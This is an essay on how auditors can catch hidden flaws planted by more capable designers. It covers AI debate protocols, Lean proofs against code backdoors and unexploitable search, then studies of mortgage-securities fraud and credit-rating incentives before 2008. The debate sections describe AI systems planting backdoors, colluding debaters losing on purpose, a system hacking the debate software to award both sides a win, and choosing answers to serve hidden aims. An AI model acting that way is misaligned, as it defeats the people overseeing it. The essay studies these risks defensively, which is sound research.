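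One of their illustrations uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that it is not prime, but nobody is known to have found its factors. In a variant of their example, a designer insists that it is prime, divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of RSA-2048 into ten ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten statements is false, but the rival would have to factor the number to know which, and a random guess has a one in ten chance of being right. The designer then divides the chosen range into ten again, and after a few rounds the rival has almost certainly chosen a range that does not contain the factor.

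The rival can tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest rival can say the same about a long, correct argument. Barnes and Christiano don't expect the RSA example to fool a judge, who could see that searching for factors is much harder than proving that the test works. They were more worried by their physics debates, because for every question they were studying, they could apparently construct a dishonest argument that they could not distinguish from an honest one.

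In their recipe, a debater who must defend an answer picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then argues that this claim supports the answer. After many repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer has collected enough plausible falsehoods to defend it. Honest arguments could look just as unwieldy, since one already had about 30 claims when less than half of it had been written out.

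Random checks don't help much when only one step of a long argument is false. If the argument has 1,000 steps, a judge has to check 950 of them for a 95% chance of finding the false one. If at least 100 steps would have to be false for the conclusion to fail, about 30 random checks would give the same chance of catching a bad argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support only arguments that are short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. A designer who plants a flaw would prefer a long argument that fails if any one step is false.

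### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) address obfuscated arguments by requiring the designer to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The rival checks every step and names one that is wrong, and the judge asks a person about only that step. For an argument of a million steps, the rival must make a million checks, but the number of human judgements does not grow with the argument's length. The honest side needs only polynomial computing time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

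This helps against planted flaws because the rival only has to predict what a careful person would think of each step, and no longer has to discover anything difficult. The designer also has to show that a model is safe, which it has not done if it cannot write a complete argument that the model has no backdoor.

However, an AI system may reach a conclusion in a few steps that use concepts people don't have, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* warns that a version of the argument that people can judge may be far too long for the system to produce. If translating an argument for people squares its length, a million steps become a trillion.

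People also disagree, and small differences in judgement can add up over many steps. For this case, the theorem assumes that a small shift in people's answers shifts the final result by at most *K* times as much. The designer predicts what share of people would agree with each step. In the paper's example, an AI reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one study, predicting that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the rival objects, the judge asks people and compares their answers with the prediction.

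The number of answers needed doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it grows with *K*². With *K* = 1, the constants in the paper give about 20 million answers. A practical version would have to use much rougher estimates.

### Letting the rival say how unsure it is

The 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, goes back to short debates but changes the rival's job. The rival no longer has to say which claim is false:

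1. The designer splits its claim into a few subclaims.
2. The rival gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims.
3. The designer picks one subclaim and says whether the rival has rated it too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The designer earns points if its answer agrees with the rival's opening estimate. It earns more by predicting how the rival's estimate of a claim will differ from what the rival's next estimates imply, or from the final human verdict.

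In the RSA example, the rival can now say that exactly one of the ten statements is false, and that each is 90% likely to be true. The designer doesn't know which one is false either. If it bets that the rival's 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable rival can hold down a dishonest designer's average score using only moderately more computing than the designer. The computing the rival needs grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so the designer must split its claims into very few subclaims in each round.

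For an honest designer to win, its argument must also be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. If 100 of those 400, picked at random, turn out to be worthless and count against the drug, the majority disappears. Each favourable study had a 25% chance of being picked, so ρ is 4. Now suppose an argument has ten steps that must all hold, and one step, picked at random, is wrong. Each step has a 10% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 10.

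Instability also increases the number of debates needed for training. With *d* levels of subclaims, developers need on the order of ρ^*d* debates before they see a useful signal. For five levels, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if ρ is 10.

The protocol keeps false claims from winning even without stability, but it also rejects true claims whose only arguments are unstable. The claim that code has no backdoor seems to be of this kind, because one bad line anywhere can make it false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a designer could support its code with many tests, so that the case doesn't depend on any one of them. This is reasonable for ordinary bugs, but adding tests doesn't strengthen the evidence against a backdoor if they all miss its secret trigger.

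The guarantee also holds only on average, so a designer could still be wrong on a small share of questions, and a hostile designer would choose those questions carefully. The proof shows that a good rival exists, but its method for constructing one requires the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds such a rival.

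### When an equal cannot find the flaw

Suppose a bank claims that its CDOs contain no booby trap and debates a rival that is just as capable but doesn't know which loans are lemons. In the original form of debate, the rival has unlimited computing power, so it would find any trap and show it to the judge, who could count the suspicious connections. A rival limited to polynomial time cannot find the trap if the dense-subgraph assumption holds, so a dishonest bank wins.

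The 2023 protocol would require the bank to write out an argument that there is no trap, which even an honest bank probably could not do. Arora and colleagues remark that computer scientists believe there is no simple way to prove the absence of a dense subgraph, and they relate this to the conjecture that NP and coNP differ. The class coNP is the counterpart of NP in which every "no" has a short proof. Pointing out a trap is a short proof that it exists. If every graph without a trap also had a short proof that it has none, NP and coNP would be the same, which few computer scientists expect. This reasoning is about graphs in general, so some honest portfolios might still have short proofs that they contain no trap.

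Prover-estimator debate doesn't solve the problem either, because its theorem covers only questions where both "yes" and "no" have proofs that can be checked with human help. A rival that cannot tell rigged portfolios from honest ones can only estimate how common rigged ones are. If 1% are rigged, it will give every bank a 1% chance of having rigged its portfolio, and the judge will learn nothing about any particular bank.

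### When the rival colludes

The protocols also need a rival that tries to win. Irving and colleagues made the game zero-sum partly because two sides that were both rewarded for seeming honest could agree on a consistent set of lies. They also suggest using the same trained network for both sides so that neither is stronger, but then both sides will share any hidden aim it has. The rival could then accept a false step and lose on purpose, and none of the theorems covers this case. A rival from another developer might be less likely to share the designer's aims.

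Collusion can arise without a hidden aim. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both systems learn to be honest and then, without lies to practice on, lose the ability to point them out. One of them then starts lying again and wins for a while. They also worry that a sufficiently capable system could break into the software that runs the debate and award both sides a win.

### Proofs that a small program can check

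An auditor who receives a complete formal proof doesn't need a rival. In Lean, a programming language that mathematicians use for formal proofs, an author writes a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. The check is the same no matter who wrote the proof, even if the author is far more capable than the auditor. The auditor does have to trust the kernel, but it is small enough that programmers have written independent versions. A false proof would have to get past every version the auditor runs.

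AI systems can now write such proofs on a very large scale. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of agents directed by the company's staff wrote it in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

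Debate researchers have made errors too. The original main theorem on prover-estimator debate was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the paper's July 2026 version corrects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a Lean proof of the 2023 theorem on noisy human judgement, and they tell readers who are unsure about the constants to trust the Lean version.

A proof can also rule out a backdoor that testing would almost certainly miss. Suppose a function should return the larger of two 64-bit numbers. There are about 10^38 possible pairs, but a proof needs only two cases, one where the first number is at least as large as the second and one where it is smaller. If a designer makes the function return the wrong number for one secret pair, the claim that it works for every pair is false, and the kernel will reject any attempted proof. In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee proposed that code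 suppliers attach proofs of this kind, which recipients would check before running the code.

The auditor still has to refuse code that comes without a proof, and some of that code will be fine. This is easier to accept if AI systems can write the proofs easily, as the results in mathematics suggest they increasingly can. But a designer cannot supply a short proof when none exists, so this approach has the same difficulty with booby traps as debate does.

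### Proving the right thing

Once a designer's proof has been checked, the auditor has to examine the statement it proves instead of the artifact. Suppose an auditor asks for a program that sorts a list, and the designer proves that the program's output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the auditor also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Even then, the proof doesn't rule out a program that sorts correctly and also sends a copy of the list to a stranger.

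Definitions can mislead too. Lean's standard library defines division by zero to give zero, and subtracting 3 from 2 in its natural numbers gives zero as well. Mathematicians who use Lean know these conventions, but a hostile designer could use them to write a theorem that looks stronger than it is. If the designer also writes the specification, the designer can hide the flaw there instead. The auditor gains most when the specification is short, as with Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes one line to state. A complete specification of a large program may itself be too long to check.

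The world may also differ from the model in the proof. The operating-system kernel seL4 has a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification, but the proof assumes that the processor works as described and doesn't cover how long operations take. In 2018 researchers published Spectre, an attack that uses timing to read secrets from memory on many common processors.

Many things that people want from AI systems, such as sound research advice or a fair contract, have no exact specification that could be written in Lean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters supply Lean proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. A hostile designer would then have a reason to hide its flaw in the claims that nobody can formalise, or in the step that connects them to the proved ones.

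### Taking away the designer's choices

An auditor can also limit what a designer can hide by fixing how the designer makes choices that don't affect quality. SHA-256, a standard method for computing short fingerprints of files, takes its starting values from the square roots of the first eight primes. This makes it harder to suspect that its designers picked numbers with a secret weakness. But a designer with a million equally natural recipes could still try them all and keep one that happens to produce weak values.

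Random numbers work better if the designer commits to a procedure before seeing them. The two sides can generate the numbers themselves. In the 2023 protocol, each side contributes a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they keep the fractional part of the sum, so 0.83 and 0.45 give 0.28. If either side picks at random, the result is random whatever the other side does. The auditor must also prevent restarts, because a designer allowed 1,000 tries can wait for a one-in-1,000 result.

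This is harder to arrange when an AI system writes code or gives advice, because there is no list of acceptable answers to draw from. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) describes the risk that a system could always give good answers but choose among them to serve a hidden aim. One possible fix is to pick a random scrambling function and accept only solutions that it maps to a string of *k* zeros. With *k* = 20, the designer has to try about a million solutions to find one. But variable names, comments and spacing in a few hundred lines of code may leave thousands of bits of freedom. Removing that freedom would require a *k* in the thousands, and no designer could find a solution that met such a constraint.

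They propose a game instead. A rival secretly picks a category of "evil" solutions, and the designer then submits a solution. The designer wins if its solution falls outside the category. If it falls inside, the rival can win by producing a similarly high-scoring solution outside the category. With unlimited computing power, the designer's best strategy is to choose uniformly among all high-scoring solutions. If every bad solution has a good one near it with a similar score, at least half of the designer's solutions will be good.

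Limiting the chance of a bad answer to 50% is useless if one bad answer is a disaster, but it is more useful against a flaw that depends on many choices. If a hidden flaw needs ten independent choices to turn out as the designer wants, and each has a 50% chance of doing so, it will succeed about once in 1,000 attempts.

In the comments, one reader objected that the game could push a well-meaning system into giving bad answers half the time, and preferred training systems to stay close to what a human would write. The reply was that consistently good behaviour should already be close to the game's equilibrium, and that copying people would limit the system to human ability and require a lot of human work. The discussion also includes a proposal to train a model to write code with security holes, train it further on the game, and see whether the holes become as rare as they were before the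 first round of training.

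## What was hidden in mortgage-backed securities before 2008, and who could have found it

Arora and colleagues proved that a bank could rig its CDOs without buyers noticing, but nobody has shown that a bank did so. Researchers and investigators have documented cruder practices, in which sellers passed on false statements about individual mortgages, banks bought loans that their own reviewers had marked as failing, and an investor helped choose the contents of a CDO in order to bet against it. In most of these cases, someone could have found the flaw with ordinary records and moderate effort.

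### Comparing loan files with other records

Sellers of mortgage-backed securities gave investors a file of facts about each loan, including whether the borrower would live in the house and whether the house also secured a second loan, known as a second lien. Both facts matter a lot for risk. People give up a rental property more readily than their home, and a second lien leaves the borrower with less of their own money at stake.

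*Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries* (Piskorski, Seru and Witkin, 2015) compared sellers' statements with independent records. For 7–14% of loans, the information about the borrower's stake in the house was false, and these loans defaulted 70% more often than similar ones. The problem appeared in securities from every reputable seller examined.

The comparison data came from a credit bureau, whose records also contain mistakes. The Atlanta Fed's *Misrepresentation, or a Failure in Due Diligence?* (2013), written by three Federal Reserve economists about early versions of this research, notes that second liens were just as likely to appear only in the sellers' data as to appear only in the bureau's. Some of the apparent lies are therefore probably clerical errors.

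Griffin and Maturana (2016), in *Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?*, used cleaner data from county property records. They found at least one sign of misreporting in about 48% of loans, and these loans were 51% more likely to fall behind on payments. Strauss (2016) describes the method in a summary of the same title for investment professionals. An algorithm matched 3.1 million loans made between 2002 and 2007 to the county records. A second lien counted as unreported if the county had recorded it on the same day as the main loan. A borrower who supposedly lived in the house was suspect if the tax records went to a different, non-business address. An appraisal counted as too high if it was more than 5% above a computer model's estimate of the house's value, though the detailed regressions used a 20% threshold.

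| Statement in the loan file | Share that appeared false | Increase in likelihood of default | Interest rate on these loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no second lien | 13.4% | 97% | Similar to loans that reported a second lien |
| The owner lives in the house | 7.7% | 8% | Lower than on correctly reported second homes |
| The appraised value | 44.9% | 34% | Slightly higher than on other loans |

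Most of the 48% evidently comes from appraisals, which are the weakest evidence of fraud. If every appraisal were exactly right and the computer model's estimates had random errors with a standard deviation of 10%, about 30% of appraisals would still be more than 5% above the model's estimate. But random errors in appraisals would put them below the agreed purchase price about as often as above it, and *Collateral misreporting in the residential mortgage-backed security market* (Kruger and Maturana, 2021) found that appraisals were almost never below that price. In its data, 45% of appraisals for house purchases exactly equalled the price. Some sales with low appraisals presumably fell through, leaving no loan to study, but many appraisers probably aimed for the number the lender needed.

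### Who knew

Interest rates give some evidence of what lenders knew. Lenders charged borrowers with unreported second liens about the same rates as borrowers whose second liens were reported, so they apparently knew about the extra debt. In two-thirds of these cases, the same lender had made both loans. Borrowers who falsely said they would live in the house paid lower rates than people who admitted to buying a second home, so they had probably fooled the lender.

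Kruger and Maturana found that lenders charged more for loans with high appraisals, but the prices of the securities hardly reflected the appraisals. Either investors didn't know which pools had the inflated appraisals, or they didn't think the inflation mattered.

The false statements have been much easier to detect than to trace to their source, and researchers still disagree about where they entered. Piskorski and colleagues thought they probably entered late, after the lender had passed the loan on. In *Misreporting of second liens in portfolio mortgages and privately securitized mortgages*, Yavas and Zhu (2024) found that lenders also failed to report more than 40% of second liens on loans they kept, and concluded that the misreporting started early, with the lenders. Among loans with little documentation, those that lenders sold to investors had a 47% lower misreporting rate than similar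 loans they kept. This is hard to reconcile with a plan to cheat investors. But Strauss notes that unreported second liens clustered around the cut-offs for selling a loan on, which does suggest such a plan.

None of this required advanced mathematics. The Federal Reserve economists write that a motivated loan officer could have matched files with public records as Griffin and Maturana did. An investor was further from the borrower and would have needed to buy data and write a matching program, but the records existed when the loans were made.

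### Reviewers who found bad loans

Before buying a pool of loans from a lender, a bank would often hire a company such as Clayton Holdings to review a sample. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), a panel Congress created to investigate the crisis, took evidence from Clayton's executives. HuffPost reported that Clayton had reviewed 911,039 loans in 2006 and the first half of 2007 and had between 50% and 70% of the market.

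In *Testimony of Vicki Beal* (2010), one of those executives described the process. The bank chose the sample, generally 10% to 20% of the pool (Strauss gives 3% to 10% for the industry). Clayton's reviewers compared each file with the lender's own lending rules and the bank's stated tolerances. They graded a loan 1 if it met the rules, 2 if it broke them but had enough strengths to compensate, and 3 if it broke them without enough strengths to compensate. The lender could then improve a grade by supplying missing documents, and the bank could waive the problem, which turned a 3 into a "2W".

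About 28% of the loans failed Clayton's review. According to *All In*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, the banks accepted 39% of these loans anyway, or about 11% of all the loans reviewed.

The sampling mattered even more than the waivers. Suppose 280 of the 1,000 loans in a pool would fail review, and the bank has Clayton review a random 100. Clayton fails 28, and the bank waives 11 of those and rejects the other 17. The 900 unreviewed loans contain 252 more that would fail. The pool still contains 263 of its 280 failing loans, so the review has removed 6% of them. A bank that took the result seriously would have reviewed the rest of the pool or refused it.

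Banks sometimes asked for a larger sample, but Beal testified that they also used the findings to negotiate a lower price for the pool. A bank could therefore get a discount for the bad loans and then sell securities built from them to investors who didn't know about the discount. Clayton gave its reports only to the bank, and Beal knew of no case in which investors or rating agencies received them when a security was sold. Because the audit informed only the bank, it widened the gap in knowledge between seller and buyer that creates a market for lemons.

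Beal stressed that a loan with a failing grade would not necessarily default. A bad loan could also pass, because Clayton checked files against rules without confirming that the documents in them were authentic. A loan supported by a convincing fake payslip could get a grade of 1. The 28% therefore counts mostly visible problems, and a designer who wanted to hide something from Clayton would have had little trouble. Clayton's fee, at least, did not depend on the grade it gave.

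### A portfolio chosen by someone betting against it

The nearest thing to a planted flaw is Abacus 2007-AC1, a CDO that Goldman Sachs put together in early 2007. According to an April 2010 complaint by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the hedge fund Paulson & Co. expected many subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit, to fail. It paid Goldman about $15 million to create and market a CDO that Paulson could bet against. The CDO held no mortgages, but its investors in effect insured 90 mortgage securities, and Paulson would collect if those securities failed.

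Paulson helped choose the 90 securities. It proposed 123 to ACA Management, which had experience selecting assets for CDOs, and ACA initially accepted 55 of them. Goldman's marketing documents named ACA as the selector and didn't mention Paulson. Investors lost more than $1 billion, and Paulson made about as much. Goldman paid $550 million to settle the SEC's case. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations but acknowledged that leaving out Paulson's role had been a mistake.

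Goldman had hidden who designed the product and why, but nothing in the product itself, since the investors could see all 90 securities. ACA had the full list, relevant expertise and the power to reject any security, and it used that power. But the SEC alleged that Goldman had misled ACA into believing that Paulson would invest in the riskiest slice and so share the losses. An auditor who thinks the designer wants the product to succeed will presumably attribute a strange choice to a difference of opinion.

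It is unclear how much harm the selection did. Most similarly rated subprime securities from that period did very badly, so a neutral selector might have lost the investors nearly as much.

### What careful analysis would have cost

Paulson expected a large profit if it was right, and nobody was rushing it, so it could afford to study the mortgages. Buyers of the safest slices were in the opposite position. Hardie and MacKenzie (2014), in *The Lemon-Squeezing Problem*, argue that these slices paid too little to cover the cost of analysing them. They interviewed 90 people in the business and compared three actual securities, assuming in each case that an investor borrows $100 million to buy the highest-paying slice with the top rating, AAA:

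| | Mortgage-backed security | CDO | CDO made of CDOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor's yearly margin over borrowing costs | 0.24% | 0.40% | 1.30% |
| Margin in dollars | $240,000 | $400,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Underlying mortgages | 4,507 | 352,000 | 19,600,000 |
| Margin per mortgage | $53.25 | $1.14 | $0.07 |

The main tool was Intex, a program that takes assumptions about defaults and interest rates and calculates what each slice will receive. One bank paid $1.5 million a year for it. A single run for a mortgage-backed security took seconds, but interviewees said that good measures of risk needed a million runs with varied assumptions. At five seconds each, a million runs would take 58 days on one computer, or about an hour and a half on 1,000 computers if the work divided perfectly among them. For a CDO, a single run that modeled the individual loans took hours. At five hours each, a million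 runs would take the same 1,000 computers about seven months.

The time CDO managers had to decide on a purchase fell from a week to a day or less, and banks often sold every slice of a new mortgage-backed security within four hours. Analysts typically ran a likely scenario and perhaps three bad ones. Many CDOs had a manager who traded assets, so their contents could change after the sale. Some CDOs owned slices of each other, and one interviewee called these loops "completely intractable".

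Faster computers would make a million runs of Intex affordable, whereas they would hardly help a buyer to find a well-hidden booby trap.

Hardie and MacKenzie's comparison, which they call simplistic, also overstates the work. By the same method, a CDO three layers deep would contain 98 million mortgages, more than existed in the United States. The same loans appear repeatedly, and an analyst needs to study each only once. Investors could also have shared the cost. A buyer who only wanted the error rate in the files could have checked a random sample. If 13.4% of files omit a second lien, a sample of 1,000 will usually give an estimate within about two percentage points, whether the pool has 4,507 loans or 352,000. Even at $50 a loan, that sample would have cost an eighth of the CDO investor's margin for one year.

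Before CDOs became common, specialist investors did this work. They bought the middle slices of mortgage-backed securities, which paid enough to justify examining the loan records, and buyers of the senior slices relied on their analysis. CDOs then began buying the middle slices at higher prices and with less time for analysis than the specialists would accept. Buyers of the senior slices lost that check, though the slices themselves had not changed.

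### Did sellers use complexity to hide bad loans?

If sellers hid bad assets in complicated deals, those deals should have done worse than simple ones. Andra Ghent, Walter Torous and Rossen Valkanov tested this in *Complexity in Structured Finance* (2019). They measured complexity by features such as the length of a deal's documents and the number of its slices. Securities from more complex deals defaulted more. Among AAA securities, a one-standard-deviation increase in complexity was associated with 18% more defaults. Investors didn't receive higher yields on the complex deals, so they apparently didn't see the extra risk.

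Craig Furfine found something similar for mortgages on commercial property, such as offices and shops, in *Complexity and Loan Performance* (2014). Loans in more complex deals performed worse than loans in simpler ones. This is perhaps the more telling result, because splitting mortgage payments among investors in a more complex way gives borrowers no reason to stop paying. More likely, the loans that went into complex deals were weaker in ways that the recorded facts about them don't capture.

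The findings of both studies are consistent with deliberate hiding, but also with banks building complicated structures because their loans were weak and needed elaborate protection to get good ratings. Neither study tests for booby traps. Complexity was at least a warning anyone could see, and a buyer who avoided the securities with the longest documents would have done better.

### Honest errors

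The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission blamed the crisis on human action and inaction, not on "computer models gone haywire". But the models were badly wrong, and an error in a model can ruin a CDO even if nobody lied about the loans.

According to Hardie and MacKenzie, rating agencies and many investors treated each slice of a mortgage-backed security, as a shortcut, like a company's bond with a default risk taken from its rating. They assumed a correlation of about 0.3 between slices, where 0 would mean that the slices failed independently and 1 that they all failed together. A small group at one agency ran an experiment based more directly on the underlying mortgages and found a correlation of around 0.8. The finding had no effect because the group wasn't responsible for rating CDOs.

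Suppose a CDO contains a very large number of slices that each have a 5% chance of failing completely, and its senior tranche loses money only if more than 40% of them fail. Under the Gaussian copula, the standard model of the time, the chance of this depends heavily on the correlation:

| | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Each slice has a 5% chance of failing | 0.4% | 4.3% |
| Each slice has a 10% chance of failing | 2.5% | 9.6% |

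An analyst who is wrong about both numbers in this example underestimates the risk to the senior tranche by a factor of more than 20. Joshua Coval, Jakub Jurek and Erik Stafford argued in *The Economics of Structured Finance* (2009) that errors too small to matter much for an ordinary bond grow when a bank pools mortgages and slices the pool into tranches, and grow again when it pools those tranches.

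The Federal Reserve economists think nearly everyone made the same honest mistake of expecting house prices to keep rising. The Atlanta Fed's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013) reproduces a forecast published in August 2005 by analysts at the bank Lehman Brothers, who expected subprime deals to lose about 17% if house prices fell 5% a year for three years. Prices actually fell about 10% a year, and the economists put the eventual losses at around 23%. So Lehman's analysts understood the loans fairly well but treated a large fall in prices as very unlikely. But one bank's report doesn't show what its customers believed, and many of them seem to have relied only on the rating.

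The economists also calculate how much the false statements could have raised defaults. If 15% of loans are misreported and default 1.6 times as often, total defaults are 9% higher. An investor who trusted every file and expected 8% of loans to default would have seen 8.7%. Defaults on subprime loans from 2006 were about 40 percentage points above expectations. Griffin and Maturana's larger figures (48% of loans, 51% more delinquency) would raise the 8% only to about 10%. Misreporting helps explain why some pools did worse than others, but it can't directly explain much of the overall collapse.

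Losses on the senior slices were also smaller than the word "toxic" suggests. In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018), Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig tracked payments on privately issued residential mortgage-backed securities up to the end of 2013 and found that those rated AAA had lost 2.3% on average. That is still bad for something sold as almost free of risk, since it would cancel more than nine years of the 0.24% margin in Hardie and MacKenzie's example. But the first round of slicing mostly protected the senior slices as intended, despite the false statements in the files.

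The worst losses were on CDOs built from the junior slices of mortgage-backed securities. Larry Cordell, Yilin Huang and Meredith Williams estimated in *Collateral Damage* that investors would lose $420 billion on these CDOs, or 65% of their original value. Banks that had built them and owned mortgage lenders lost heavily on AAA slices they had kept. This suggests that the banks didn't know about the flaw, since a designer who knows a product is flawed doesn't usually keep it.

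### Few hidden traps, many missing checks

Of these cases, only Abacus comes close to a planted flaw, and anyone who knew who had picked the portfolio could easily have found it. Many of the second liens were deliberately left unreported, but county clerks had records of them. The errors in the correlations were dangerous and hard to avoid, but they were not deliberate. Clayton's reviewers found the failing loans, and the banks bought many of them anyway.

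This list is biased towards clumsy tampering, because the kind that Arora and colleagues describe would leave little evidence for a court or an economist to find. Still, a dishonest seller had hardly any reason to plan that kind of tampering across hundreds of securities, because leaving a second lien out of a file took no planning and buyers weren't checking for either.

The buyers and auditors in this market failed because they lacked time, money and interest, not ability, so their record is weak evidence about what a less able auditor could find if it tried hard. Their record also suggests that a cheap, effective check may go unused for years while a market is booming. AI systems could now match millions of loan files to county records for very little money, so cost would no longer be a reason to skip that comparison. But it would not have changed the outcome for the loans that Clayton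 rejected and the banks accepted anyway.

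## Studies of auditors' incentives: rating agencies, pollution inspectors and AI evaluators

Investors saw a rating from an agency such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) or Fitch, but never the grades that Clayton's reviewers gave to individual loans. Many relied on the rating when they decided to buy. The bank selling the security chose and paid the agency, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. Until the 1970s, the agencies had mostly sold their ratings to investors.

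A US Senate subcommittee reported in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) that S&P charged up to $750,000 to rate a CDO. An agency usually earned its full fee only if the bank used its rating, so a bank that disliked a preliminary rating could take the deal to another agency. This can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest, and it also gives agencies a reason to inflate ratings deliberately.

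### Shopping among honest ratings

Sellers had been paying for ratings for about 30 years before the boom, so the payment alone doesn't explain why ratings went wrong when they did. Skreta and Veldkamp proposed in 2009 that the trigger was the complexity of the assets. In their model, each agency's forecast is right on average, but the seller can choose which forecasts to publish. The seller gains little by choosing when the asset is simple, because the agencies nearly agree, but they disagree more about a complex asset, so the most favourable forecast is likely to be well above its true value.

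Suppose three agencies rate a security, and each is equally likely to rate it one grade too high, correctly, or one grade too low, independently of the others. Of the 27 equally likely outcomes, the highest rating is one grade too high in 19, correct in seven, and one grade too low in one. If the seller shows only the highest rating, it is too high by (19 − 1)/27, or two-thirds of a grade, on average. For a complex security whose ratings miss by three grades instead of one, the average inflation is two grades.

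| Ratings the seller obtains | Chance that the best one is too high | Average inflation if errors are one grade | Average inflation if errors are three grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 56% | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.98 | 2.95 |

A buyer who knows that the seller obtained three ratings can subtract the expected inflation. But buyers can't see unpublished ratings, so they can't distinguish a seller who asked one agency from a seller who asked ten. The seller also gains by making the product more complicated than necessary, because the ratings then differ more.

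### When the agency bends its own rating

In the model in *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009), the agencies can lie as well. An agency that privately thinks a security is bad can still rate it highly, earning the fee but risking its reputation if the security fails.

In a simplified model, the agency weighs its fee *F* against the future business, worth *R*, that it would lose if a bad security visibly failed. If the chance of such a failure is *p*, the agency gains by inflating the rating whenever *F* is greater than *pR*. Suppose the fee is $500,000 and the future business is worth $10 million. In a boom, when borrowers can refinance and only 3% of bad securities fail, the expected loss is $300,000, so inflating the rating is profitable. In a recession, when 20% fail, the expected loss rises to $2 million, which is more than the fee.

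Bolton and colleagues also predict that ratings will be more inflated when more investors take them at face value. Those investors will pay more for a highly rated security, which makes a good rating worth more to the bank. In this model, two competing agencies serve investors worse than a monopoly would, because the bank can shop between them. Bolton and colleagues recommend that the bank pay before it learns the rating, which removes the agency's reason to please the bank, and that every rating be made public, so that the bank can't hide the ones it dislikes.

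### What the ratings of CDOs show

In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), John Griffin and Dragon Tang tested whether a rating agency followed its own model when it rated 916 CDOs. The model calculated how much of each CDO could safely carry a AAA rating. The agency frequently gave a AAA rating to more than that, and it added most where the model allowed least. Before April 2007, 91% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA, the next rating down. Because of both the larger AAA amounts and the looser default standard, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating.

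Griffin and Tang found that the good reasons an agency might have to depart from a model, such as knowing that a CDO's manager is unusually skilled, explained little of the adjustment. The CDOs with larger adjustments also later suffered worse downgrades. If the adjustments had reflected real knowledge, those CDOs should have done at least as well as the others.

*The Alchemy of CDO Credit Ratings* (2009), by Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz, uses hand-collected data on 3,912 tranches of securities backed by pools of corporate loans. The typical loan was rated B+, well below investment grade, yet about 70% of the securities by value were rated AAA. The deals were also very similar to one another. S&P let banks use its rating software, so a bank could adjust a deal until it just qualified for the rating the bank wanted. Any auditor has this problem if the designer can run the auditor's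 test in private, even if nobody pays the auditor.

Pooling and slicing B+ loans is supposed to produce some AAA securities, though, so the high ratings alone don't prove that agencies inflated them. Hardly any of the AAA slices backed by company loans lost money in the crisis. The agencies did far worse on CDOs built from mortgage securities, where their assumptions about house prices and correlation were wrong. Since the agencies and their fees were the same in both cases, incentives alone can't explain the difference.

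Researchers have also tried to separate shopping from deliberate inflation. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches rated by only one agency were downgraded more often and more severely. This fits shopping, because a single rating may mean that the other agencies were less generous. But in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013), Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Tang found the opposite for AAA tranches of CDOs: those rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. If the two agencies had judged honestly and independently, the tranches they agreed on should have been safer. They also found that an agency raised its ratings above what its model supported when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. For CDOs, the agencies' own behaviour therefore seems to have mattered more than the banks' choice among honest opinions.

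The Senate subcommittee had internal emails and sworn testimony, which are more direct evidence of motives than ratings are. It described banks that threatened to take business away and an analyst at Moody's whom several banks asked to have removed from their deals. Both Moody's and S&P had introduced stricter models for new mortgage securities by 2006 but did not apply them to the ones they had already rated. The subcommittee blamed inaccurate models and a shortage of staff as well as the fees. It noted that the agencies later cut more than 90% of the AAA ratings on subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007 to junk. That figure is weaker evidence of large losses than it seems, because a security can lose its AAA rating over a small expected loss.

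### Reputation

For ordinary company bonds, the same payment system seems to have worked reasonably well. Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison, economists at the Federal Reserve, asked in 2003 whether agencies delayed downgrading their most important clients. They measured how much of the fall in a bond's price came before the downgrade, since a larger early fall would suggest the agency had waited. They found little sign of favouritism and concluded that agencies' concern for their reputation was stronger than the conflict of interest.

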